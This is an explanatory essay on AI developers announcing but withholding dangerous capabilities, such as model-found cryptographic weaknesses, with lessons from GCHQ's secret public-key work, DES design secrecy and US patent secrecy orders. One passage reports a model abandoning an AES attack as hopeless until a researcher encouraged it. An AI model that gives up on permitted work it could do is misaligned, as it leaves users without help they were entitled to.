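# Announcing dangerous AI capabilities while withholding them: lessons from the history of cryptographic secrecy

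## What it means to announce a capability and withhold it

On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement posted on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics" but did not name any algorithm. The companies had told the US government before the announcement, and they withheld their methods.

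A *withheld capability* is something a developer says it can do, or has found, without releasing the model, the method or the result. AI laboratories have announced such capabilities since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text-generating model GPT-2. The same problem arose earlier in cryptography, the study of codes and secure communication. From the 1970s on, governments, universities and companies fought over who could learn about new codes and new ways to break them, and they tried many of the arrangements that AI laboratories are now considering. This history is relevant to how an announcement affects the people who hear it and whether they have any reason to believe it.

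### From silence to full release

A developer with a dangerous result can keep silent, or it can privately tell a government or whoever can repair the weakness. Software security has a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the program's maker first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. A developer willing to reveal more can announce the result publicly without giving any way to check the claim. It can add evidence, such as a demonstration for outside examiners, while still withholding the dangerous part. It can also let selected people use the capability, or publish everything.

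Several proposals for AI research fall in the middle of this range. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the idea of sharing some results only within a fixed set of organisations that met conditions such as good information security. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a ladder with four levels. At one level, a developer shares its prompts, test records or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with vetted outsiders who try to replicate the work. At another, it registers that it is withholding material and why, then releases the material once the risk has fallen. The paper compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep the synthesis route secret. The AI case is harder than this comparison suggests, because patients, hospitals and a regulator all see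 part of a drug trial, while a laboratory that tests its own unreleased model may have no outside witness.

Developers can combine these options. In June 2026 Anthropic privately told the designers of HAWK, a proposed security standard, that one of its models had found a better way to attack their scheme. In July it published the whole attack, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) recounts. Developers also choose how widely to publicize a result. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that researchers do not run a media campaign for every paper, and choose which results to promote to which audiences. An announcement tells an expert the same thing whether it appears on a specialists' mailing list or in a press release, but the two reach different people.

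### That it can be done, where, and how

*Existence information* is the knowledge that something can be done, but not how to do it. *Location information* is a hint about where the weakness or the method lies, which narrows other people's search. The method is the complete instructions for doing it.

The HAWK attack illustrates the difference between the three kinds of information. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website really comes from its supposed sender, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours of work. The existence information was that HAWK is weaker than its designers believed. The location was a hidden symmetry in the lattice, the regular grid of points on which the scheme rests. The method was set out in a technical paper with working code.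 Earlier researchers had already proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. So if Anthropic had announced only that HAWK was weak, a specialist who knew the literature would have had a fair idea where to look. How much a bare announcement reveals depends on what others have already published, and the announcer can easily misjudge that.

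Just knowing that a capability exists can also help others reach it. In the same project, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to improve on the best attack against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The first runs made no progress, and Claude ended them by saying that such a well-studied cipher had nothing left to find. A researcher then wrote that models tend to think the task is impossible and so do not try. After that message and a few more like it, Claude worked for several days and produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though it is still far from practical and does not threaten the full cipher. The researcher was only encouraging Claude and did not know that a better attack existed, so this is weak evidence of how much a true announcement would help a rival. Still, people put little effort into a problem they think is hopeless, and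 learning that someone has solved it removes that reason for giving up.

Location information leaks more easily than a developer might expect, because experts can infer it from small details. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's codes and breaks other people's, urged a faster move to newer cryptography without naming a broken algorithm. The same day, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from which systems the agency wanted listed for checking and which it still allowed that one family, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list, because the agency's older guidance already specified the systems it still allowed. If Hurst is right, the list was not a hint, and anyone who searched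 for a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves because of it may have searched in the wrong place.

### Keeping back a model, a method or a finding

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists what AI researchers can publish or hold back separately: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. A coarser division is enough for discussing withheld capabilities.

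A single finding, such as a flaw in one cipher, may fit on a page. Nobody can ration it, because anyone who reads it then knows it. But it can become less dangerous, because once defenders replace the cipher, the flaw threatens only messages that somebody recorded before the change.

A model is almost the opposite. Its developer can run it on its own computers, answer some requests, refuse others and cut off a customer who misuses it. The developer can also choose a *staged release*, publishing the model in steps with the strongest version last. But repairing one flaw does not make the model harmless, since it can go on to find the next. A method is a technique for training such a model or for steering it towards such results. Staff who know a method carry that knowledge with them, and its value to outsiders depends on their equipment. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld all three.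 They did not release the models or publish the methods, and they restricted access to the findings.

### Who is listening

Competitors learn from an announcement that a goal is reachable and that somebody else has reached it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, warns that developers who discover they are falling behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. It also suggests that a developer report only that a model has passed some threshold, and set the threshold high to avoid sharing fine detail. Competitors would still learn from such a report that someone is ahead of them, but not by how much.

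Attackers who lack the method can still act on the news. They can look for the weakness themselves and may find it without access to the first party's work, which is called *independent rediscovery*. They can also try to steal the method. Against encryption they have an easier option, which is to store intercepted messages now and decrypt them when a method turns up. The NSA warned, in a notice quoted by Valsorda, that adversaries were already doing this. Defenders care about the *exposed period*, the time between an attacker gaining a capability and defenders finishing their protection against it. An announcement can shorten that period by getting defenders to start early, or lengthen it by leading attackers to gain the capability sooner. Which effect is larger varies from case to case and is a question for the formal models of disclosure.

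A warning helps defenders only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that sounding an alarm helps little if defenders already know of the danger, and that its value depends on whether a remedy exists and how hard it is to spread. The encryption announcement of December 2026 was a favourable case by that test. Standards already existed for *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption and signature methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, and the companies said that the weaknesses did not affect those standards. An administrator could therefore start replacing old systems without knowing what was wrong with them. Defenders could do far less if a laboratory announced a new way to make a pathogen and no vaccine was expected.

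Regulators can respond with money, rules or orders to keep quiet, and they can demand to see what is withheld from the public. They are also an awkward audience, because a government that regulates disclosure usually has an intelligence service that would like to exploit the weakness. The same state can be regulator, defender and attacker at once, and these overlapping roles shaped much of the history of cryptographic secrecy.

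All of these people have to decide whether the claim is true. A developer may gain customers, investors or political influence by seeming to have a powerful capability, and readers can't tell from an announcement without supporting details whether it is true. Some results are much easier to check than others. Anthropic's researchers could test an attack on a shortened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovered it. The AES attack required too much computation to run, and two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the argument for it was sound.

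### Ciphers, keys and bits of security

A *cipher* is a procedure that turns a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. The *key* is a string of binary digits, or bits, that controls the procedure, so the same message produces different unreadable text under a different key. *Cryptanalysis* is the study of how to break ciphers and other cryptographic systems.

The crudest attack is brute-force search, or trying every key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years. A thousand such machines would get through the 56-bit keys within a day, but even a billion would need about eleven trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

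Cryptographers use the same scale for attacks faster than brute force. A system offers *k* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ᵏ units of effort. In *Universal security*, Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé express this effort as the amount of water the same energy would boil. A 65-bit attack would take enough energy to boil an Olympic swimming pool, and breaking AES with a 128-bit key would take enough to boil all the water on Earth 16,000 times over.

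AES is a secret-key system, in which both parties use the same key and must have shared it beforehand. In a public-key system, each person has two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message to her with her public key, but only her private key will decrypt it, so people who have never met can communicate securely. Digital signatures use a similar pair of keys. The signer signs with her private key, and others check the signature with her public key.

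Public-key systems need a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product takes enormously longer. Elliptic-curve systems use points on a certain kind of curve. Adding a point to itself a secret number of times is quick, but working out that number from the result is slow.

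The keys must be longer than their security level because attackers have shortcuts against these problems. The best general attack on an elliptic curve takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, so a 256-bit curve gives about 128 bits of security. RSA needs 3072 bits for the same level, according to the official US equivalences in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*. These figures are estimates. The US table lists 2048-bit RSA at 112 bits, while Lenstra and colleagues arrive at about 106, a 64-fold difference in the estimated work to break it. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, therefore call the 128-bit level of AES-128, RSA-3072 and a standard 256-bit curve a conjecture that had come to look stable after extensive attempts to break them.

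A new mathematical idea can suddenly reduce the work needed to break a system, even though its keys stay the same length. Before Anthropic's attack, experts expected that breaking the smallest version of HAWK would take 2⁶⁴ steps. The attack reduced this to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, the time needed falls from 585 years to about five minutes. Larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to break. A fall from 128 bits of security to 120 would also count as a weakness, but it would put nobody's messages in danger. Cook (2026) explains in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that cryptographers call a system "broken" when it gives less security than they had believed, even if the attack is impractical. An announcement of "weaknesses" with no figure attached could therefore mean almost anything from a minor theoretical result to an urgent practical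 threat.

### Why cryptographers distrust secrets

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is partly for practical reasons, since enemies capture machines, employees change sides, and a key can be replaced in moments while a whole system takes years. Openness also lets cryptographers gather evidence that a cipher is secure. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard or that AES has no shortcut, so confidence in a cipher comes from the number of capable people who have attacked it and failed, and they can only attack a design they can read. Public review does catch bad designs. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round of the US competition for post-quantum standards. Cryptographers therefore treat a secret design as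 a warning sign, whatever its maker's reputation.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the design of cryptographic systems and does not require anyone who breaks one to publish the attack. But open review depends on attackers publishing. A company that announces a break but withholds the attack asks cryptographers to take on trust the kind of claim they are trained to check.

### How far the comparison carries

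Cryptography is a useful comparison for AI because in both fields the dangerous object is largely knowledge. A state that learns how to build a nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium, and inspectors can look for the plants that make it. A method for breaking a cipher is a few pages of mathematics, which people can copy freely, send across borders without shipping anything, and remember once they have understood it. Restricting it means restricting what people write and say, and the legal disputes over cryptography began with such restrictions.

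Frontier AI differs from cryptography in at least one important way, because someone who reads how a laboratory trained its best model still needs a great deal of computing power to build one. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe expect published weights to matter most to people who could not pay for the training themselves. Withholding a model can therefore delay rivals, at least poorer ones, in a way that withholding a theorem cannot. But the need for computing power protects the model much better than it protects what the model finds. Anthropic estimated that discovering the HAWK attack cost about $100,000 in model use, and once the attack was written down, a reader could run it without a frontier model.

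## Discoveries kept silent: British public-key cryptography and the design of DES, 1970 to 1997

Before laboratories announced capabilities while withholding them, people who made a cryptographic discovery usually told nobody. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists gain by publishing first, but a cryptographer's work is worth most when adversaries know least about it. He wrote this account in 1987, and GCHQ released it ten years later. Two discoveries from the 1970s stayed secret until outsiders made them again, and both are dated well enough to measure the delay. One is public-key cryptography, which Ellis describes. The other is a way of attacking ciphers that IBM's engineers knew about when they designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher for unclassified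 data.

### Encryption without a shared secret

In the 1960s, armed forces had to deliver huge quantities of secret keys, because the sender and recipient of a message needed the same key. Everyone, including Ellis, assumed this was unavoidable. If the recipient knows nothing that an eavesdropper doesn't, how could he read a message that the eavesdropper can't?

A wartime report from the Bell telephone company changed Ellis's mind. It proposed that the recipient of a call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient could subtract it because he had made it. The scheme was impractical, but it worked without a shared secret because the recipient helped hide the message.

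Ellis wondered in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had a proof that they could. It uses three lookup tables. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*. The sender looks up *x* and the message together in the second table and sends back the entry, *z*. The recipient then looks up *z* and *k* together in the third table to get the message. If the tables are large and random enough, even an eavesdropper who has all three and sees both *x* and *z* can't work back from *x* to *k*, and without *k* she can't use the third table.

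Nobody could build tables of that size. In *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, his secret report of January 1970, Ellis claimed only that a solution existed in theory. The report contained almost nothing but existence information, and nearly four years passed before anyone at GCHQ turned the idea into a usable system. Ellis blamed the delay on his own weakness in number theory.

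Clifford Cocks, a Cambridge graduate, supplied the missing mathematics in November 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a system in which the recipient multiplies two large primes and sends the product, N, to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. With the primes 3 and 5, for example, N is 15, and a message of 7 becomes 13, because 7¹⁵ leaves 13 when divided by 15. The recipient uses the primes to work out how to decrypt it. In this case, she cubes 13 and divides by 5, which leaves 2, and divides 13 by 3, which leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves those remainders is 7. An eavesdropper would have to factor N, which is impractical for large primes. Cocks's system is essentially the one now called RSA.

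Two months later Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson described a different scheme, in which the message passes between two people three times. The scheme, set out in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), works because the two can add and remove their encryption in any order. He later found a simpler scheme, which he did not write up until August 1976. Two people agree openly on a base *x* and a large modulus *q*, and each picks a secret number, *a* or *b*. One sends the remainder when *x*ᵃ is divided by *q*, and the other sends the remainder for *x*ᵇ. Each then raises the number he receives to his own secret power and divides by *q* again. Both are left with the remainder for *x*ᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key.

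### The same ideas in public

Whitfield Diffie, then at Stanford, knew nothing of this work. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls hearing in 1974 that an IBM cipher was about to become a national standard. He reasoned that the NSA would not want a strong cipher it couldn't read, but would look terrible if it were caught endorsing a weak one. That led him to think about ciphers with a *trap door*, a hidden weakness that only the designer can use, and "perhaps ultimately" about public-key cryptography. If his memory is right, the NSA's secrecy about the cipher helped him discover what a British agency was keeping secret.

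Diffie and his colleague Martin Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. In November they published the key exchange that Williamson had written up three months earlier. Hellman has since argued that the exchange should also be named after Ralph Merkle, who developed the underlying concept of public key distribution. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT issued the paper on RSA.

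Getting from the idea to RSA therefore took ten months in public and 46 months at GCHQ. A single comparison proves little, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman may simply have been quick. But only people inside a closed community could read Ellis's report, and the problem went unsolved there until someone who knew enough number theory took it up. Publication brought the problem to many such people at once.

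### What GCHQ got for its silence

Ellis would not discuss applications, so GCHQ may have used the discovery in ways that remain secret. Public evidence suggests that it made little use of its lead. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) was still responding to estimates of the equipment's cost and speed. He had also come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that his method was hard to break, though he conceded that ordinary ciphers had no such proof either. Without a proof, cryptographers rely on a record of failed attacks. A method known to only a few people can't easily build up that record, so secrecy deprived GCHQ of the evidence it needed to trust its own invention.

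Outsiders also saw uses that Ellis does not mention in his history. Ellis liked the symmetry of RSA, in which the same operation encrypts and decrypts, because it simplified the machinery. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman used the symmetry to make digital signatures, and named signatures first in the title of their paper. Ellis seems to have recognised the difference. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, he told Diffie when they met in 1982 that "you did more with it than we did".

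Because of the secrecy, the public got a tool for protecting its own messages a few years later than it could have. It's hard to say how much that mattered when few people had computers to connect. The loss to the three inventors is clearer, since GCHQ did not acknowledge them until December 1997, twenty years after RSA appeared. By then the secrecy no longer kept the methods from anyone.

The evidence for GCHQ's claim to have discovered public-key cryptography first came from its own files. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that GCHQ began to release six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ's director later published Ellis's two original reports from 1970. The claim was easy to accept because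 the mathematics was already public and accepting it didn't require anyone to replace a system or change a law.

### An American standard with unexplained tables

The secrecy around DES was harder to accept, because people had to decide whether to trust the cipher with their data. In 1973 and 1974 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for ciphers suitable for unclassified government data. IBM submitted one based on a system it had sold for cash transactions. The bureau consulted the NSA, published the design in March 1975 and made it a standard in 1977.

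DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key. It splits them into two halves and puts the halves through 16 rounds. In each round it mixes one half with part of the key, sends the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, shuffles the output and combines it with the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. The security of DES depends on the numbers in those tables, because the rest of the cipher is linear and an attacker could undo it with simple algebra. IBM published the numbers but would not explain how it had chosen them.

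The Bureau of Standards held a workshop on the problem in September 1976, with 42 participants. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records a two-day argument. Walter Tuchman of IBM told the meeting that the company had unintentionally used classified design principles. The NSA had asked IBM not to reveal them or the details of any attack IBM had tried. Tuchman insisted that the structure of the tables made DES stronger and that 17 person-years of analysis had found no shortcut.

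Some participants were not reassured. John Scantlin, whose company expected to protect large money transfers with DES, complained that he knew how the cipher worked but not why, and feared that the S-boxes concealed a trap door. Hellman argued that the NSA had an interest in imposing a weak cipher. Robert Morris of Bell Labs thought well-designed S-boxes should be better than random ones, but the refusal to discuss the design shocked him. An official from the Bureau of Standards replied that it was improper to assume wrongdoing without evidence. This was fair, but the evidence that might have settled the matter was classified. Most participants accepted Tuchman's explanation and thought DES should become a standard for the time being.

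### The argument over the key

The objection that the key was too short required no secret information. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and Diffie first estimated that a $650 million machine could search them in a week. In their 1977 analysis, he and Hellman lowered the figures to $20 million and a day. Their design used a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, and would try every possible key in about 20 hours.

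Other estimates were much higher. An earlier government workshop had put the cost at $72 million or more and the completion date at 1990. Tuchman thought the manufacturer would have to spend about ten times Diffie and Hellman's figure, and he did not believe anyone would build such a machine. Hellman replied that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years, so a key that was barely adequate in 1976 would soon be inadequate.

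In April 1978 the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported on a classified inquiry into these suspicions in *Unclassified Summary* (1978). They found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but that it had not tampered with the design and IBM had made all the decisions. Most of the scientists they consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

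This assurance was more independent than IBM's, but readers of the summary still couldn't inspect the evidence. The committee had also confirmed part of what the critics suspected about the key. The forecast of five to ten years was reasonable if users then moved to something stronger, but they didn't. In 1993, with DES still in wide use, Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research designed a machine costing less than a million dollars that would find a key every three hours. In 1998 a public machine settled the argument over the key's length.

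### Following the differences

Cryptographers without access to secret research learned why IBM had designed the S-boxes as it did when they discovered *differential cryptanalysis*, the attack the S-boxes were meant to resist. The attacker can have a DES machine encrypt messages of her choice but doesn't know its key. She encrypts two related messages and traces only the places where they differ, because she can't trace a single message without knowing the key bits that every round mixes in.

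This works because mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages. For example, 0110 and 0101 differ in their last two bits. A key of 1100 flips the first two bits of each, giving 1010 and 1001, which still differ in their last two bits. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing either input.

The S-box changes that difference, but some output differences are more likely than others. For any given input difference, the 64 possible inputs to an S-box form 32 pairs. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example in which only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur, and one of them accounts for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who guesses that output difference will be right a quarter of the time.

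She then links such bets from round to round. In the best known chain against DES, the two messages differ at the inputs to three neighbouring S-boxes in every other round, but the outputs of those S-boxes must be the same. This happens about once in 234 tries. An attack on the full cipher needs it to happen six times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 2⁴⁷.

When a pair of messages follows the chain, the attacker knows what difference to expect near the end of the cipher and can see the difference in the output. Only certain keys could turn the first difference into the second. She lists those keys and tests each by trial encryption. Pairs that left the chain give her wrong keys, which the test eliminates.

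In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) used this method to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Breaking the full 16 rounds was much harder, and their attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen texts. A search of every key takes 2⁵⁶ trials, or 2⁵⁵ with a trick that exploits a symmetry in the cipher. By that count, the search takes at least 256 times as much work as the attack.

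Coppersmith, who had helped to design the S-boxes, called this comparison misleading. An attacker can test keys on her own computers, but the target's machine has to encrypt the chosen texts. Those texts total more than 10¹⁵ bytes, which would take about 40 years to encrypt at a million bytes a second. Biham and Shamir showed that the attack still works if the target changes keys frequently, since the attacker can combine texts from different keys. Even so, searching all the keys was more practical for anyone with money to spend on hardware.

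### Why IBM said nothing

According to Coppersmith, IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, called it the "T attack", and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One rule was that if two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, so that differences spread quickly to other S-boxes. With another rule, the designers made the three-box chain as unlikely as they could.

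Coppersmith says IBM kept the design rules secret because they would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided that if the rules were published, the United States would lose its advantage over other countries in cryptography. He does not describe any case in which the NSA used the technique, so the value of that advantage is unknown. Some of the harm from the secrecy is easier to identify. In 1988 and 1990, researchers used the same family of ideas to break two versions of FEAL, a cipher proposed by the Japanese telephone company NTT. NTT's designers might have avoided the weakness if IBM had published.

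Secrecy about the design rules also distorted the public review of DES. One of Morris's colleagues at Bell Labs repeatedly urged that IBM replace the S-boxes with random ones to rule out a trap door. Random S-boxes would almost certainly have broken the rules that Coppersmith later listed, so the change would have weakened DES.

Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own work, and he says in the paper that he has strong opinions about it. But anyone could check his rules against the published tables, which they couldn't do with the assurances of the 1970s. Two outsiders, Biham and Shamir, had also already reached a similar conclusion. The conference version of their *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1991) noted the "crucial role" of the unpublished design rules. That is good evidence that the S-boxes were strong against differential cryptanalysis, although it can't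 rule out a trap door of some other kind.

IBM had told the truth about the S-boxes in 1976, but the critics were right that the key was too short. Outsiders could not tell which assurance was sound, because both came from the same organisations without explanation. The NSA's known involvement in shortening the key made the secrecy about the S-boxes look more suspicious, although it was innocent.

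### How long the secrets lasted

The table measures each delay from the earliest dated evidence of the secret discovery to the public paper.

| Result | Known in secret | Published by others | Delay | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 1997 |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | 1997 |
| Key exchange | August 1976, invented earlier | November 1976 | 3 months from the written note, under 3 years from invention | 1997 |
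| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | July 1990 | about 16 years | 1994 |

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret far longer than public-key cryptography, even though IBM had published a large clue, the DES S-box tables. Hellman, Merkle, Diffie and others worked out several of the S-box rules by studying the tables in 1976, but they did not see what the rules were for. The tables showed where to look, but they did not lead to the attack for more than a decade. One plausible reason is that DES resisted the technique so well that people attacking DES had little chance of discovering the technique by accident. Public-key cryptography, by contrast, solved a problem that outsiders already had and were working on.

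In 1989, Coppersmith recounts, Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES at a conference without revealing how it worked. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on FEAL, shortly before Biham and Shamir published theirs. The method had stayed out of the open literature for about 15 years, but it was published only about a year after Shamir showed publicly that it existed. Murphy may not have drawn on the demonstration, since earlier work on FEAL already contained some of the ideas.

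The secret groups did not know everything that outsiders later found. Ellis admits that GCHQ had not anticipated Merkle and Hellman's public-key system based on the knapsack problem, though that system proved weak. Around 1993 Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text than the differential attack and does not require the attacker to choose it. IBM's rules gave DES some protection against linear cryptanalysis, but Coppersmith did not recall the team using a stronger rule that would have helped more. The DES case makes it plausible that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses announced in December 2026, but these examples are a reason to treat that speculation with caution.

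Two cases show that a secret can last three years or sixteen, but not how long one typically lasts. Both are known only because outsiders found the same result and the people who had kept it secret later admitted it. Discoveries that nobody has found again are missing from the record, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. The dates also don't show how long a secret kept an adversary out, because they record only when someone published. If a Soviet cryptographer had found differential cryptanalysis in 1980, he would have had the same reasons as the NSA to keep quiet.

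## Patent secrecy orders and prepublication review, 1977 to 1989

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the society, which had published Diffie and Hellman's work. He complained that it was "publishing and exporting" articles on encryption, a subject covered by US arms-export rules, and warned that these "modern weapons technologies" could have "more than academic effect". If he was right, a scientist who published a paper that foreigners could read was exporting arms without a licence and could go to prison. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts in Stanford's alumni magazine.

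Meyer did not name Hellman but listed the journal issues that contained his papers. Hellman was about to present new work with his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig at an IEEE symposium on October 10, so he asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether they could go ahead. Three days before the symposium, Schwartz replied that they could. He wrote that the rules on classified information did not seem to cover unclassified research. A prosecutor might stretch the arms-export law to cover a public talk, but that case could easily fail on First Amendment grounds. Schwartz added that Stanford would defend Hellman but could not go to jail for him. He advised the students not to speak, because a long court case would hurt them more than it would hurt Hellman, who had tenure. They still wanted to speak until they talked to their families. In the end they stood on the stage while Hellman presented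 their papers, and the government took no action.

The letter also delayed the distribution of a technical memo on RSA. *Scientific American* had described the system in August 1977, and RSA's inventors had offered the memo to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. About 7,000 people asked for it. MIT held back the mailing for some months while its lawyers considered Meyer's warning, then mailed the copies.

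Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter, denied that the agency was trying to suppress research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The letter delayed one memo and kept two students from speaking for an afternoon, but it also led the *New York Times* to cover their work.

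Hellman had already tried to avoid this kind of conflict by asking NSA staff which areas of cryptography he should stay out of, but they would not tell him. They had an obvious reason, since anyone who saw a list of forbidden topics would have known where to look. But their refusal left Hellman, who was willing to cooperate, with no way to do so.

### How a patent secrecy order works

The government did have a clear legal power over some private inventions. To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to build it, so a published patent can also help a foreign army. Congress first allowed the government to keep patent applications secret during the First World War. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power permanent (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*).

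Patent Office staff first compare each new application with a list of sensitive subjects. The government keeps the current list secret, but it has released the 1971 version, which included inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons. If an application looks sensitive, the office shows it to the defence agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, an agency head who thinks publication would harm national security notifies the Commissioner of Patents, who must then order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

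Under a secrecy order, the Patent Office continues to examine the application but does not publish it or grant the patent. An inventor who knowingly breaks the order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, under the U.S. Code. The office can also declare the invention abandoned, and the inventor then loses any claim to compensation.

An order lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. During a national emergency, it stays in force without renewal until six months after the emergency ends. Landau points out in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the emergency declared in 1950 for the Korean War lasted until 1978. Agencies therefore did not have to renew their orders during the Act's first quarter-century.

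An inventor can petition for release, but the Patent Office passes the petition to the defence agency for a decision, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The inventor can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

Compensation is difficult to get. While the order is in force, an inventor can claim it only after the Patent Office has said it would otherwise grant the patent. The claim goes to the agency that asked for the order. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But an inventor who may not show a product to anyone has no customers or investors to call as witnesses. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes the 1980 case *Constant v. United States*, in which the court accepted that lost financing and licences could count as damage. The inventor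 still received nothing after trial because his evidence was too speculative. A House committee concluded the same year, in a report quoted by Nestor, that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

The Act has a large gap because it covers only people who apply for a patent, not scientists who simply publish. US law also lets an inventor publish first and apply for a patent within a year, and by then a secrecy order has little left to protect. The House committee complained that private inventors had to choose between giving up ownership of their ideas and risking confiscation.

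### The orders on Davida, Nicolai and Shamir

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, invented an encryption device to protect computers from intruders. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. About six months later, Davida received a letter imposing a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. The letter threatened him with prison if he explained his invention to anyone except federal agents. It gave no reason and did not specify how long the order would last or whether he could appeal.

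Davida protested, the university's chancellor appealed to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had paid for the research, and newspapers covered the dispute. The government lifted the order in June 1978, about two months after imposing it, and blamed a "bureaucratic snafu".

Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle waited longer for the Patent Office to lift their secrecy order. They had applied for a patent on a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell, and the office had imposed the order, again at the NSA's request. It lifted the order in October 1978, after they too protested publicly. Unlike Davida, who had the support of a university and a government funder, they had a product that the order kept them from selling.

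The best documented case came nine years later. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had designed a form of zero-knowledge proof that let the holder of a chip card prove her identity without revealing the secret stored on it. They applied for a US patent on July 9, 1986. The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request on January 6, 1987, three days before the deadline for doing so.

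By then the three had spent a summer lecturing on the scheme at universities in several countries, and had presented it in California at the world's main congress of mathematicians and, a week later, at the leading American conference on cryptography. The order required them to warn every American who had learned of the research and to give the Patent Office the names of any foreigners who had. They had also submitted a paper to a computer science conference in New York, so Shamir wrote to tell the organisers that they were supposed to destroy their copies and warn the referees.

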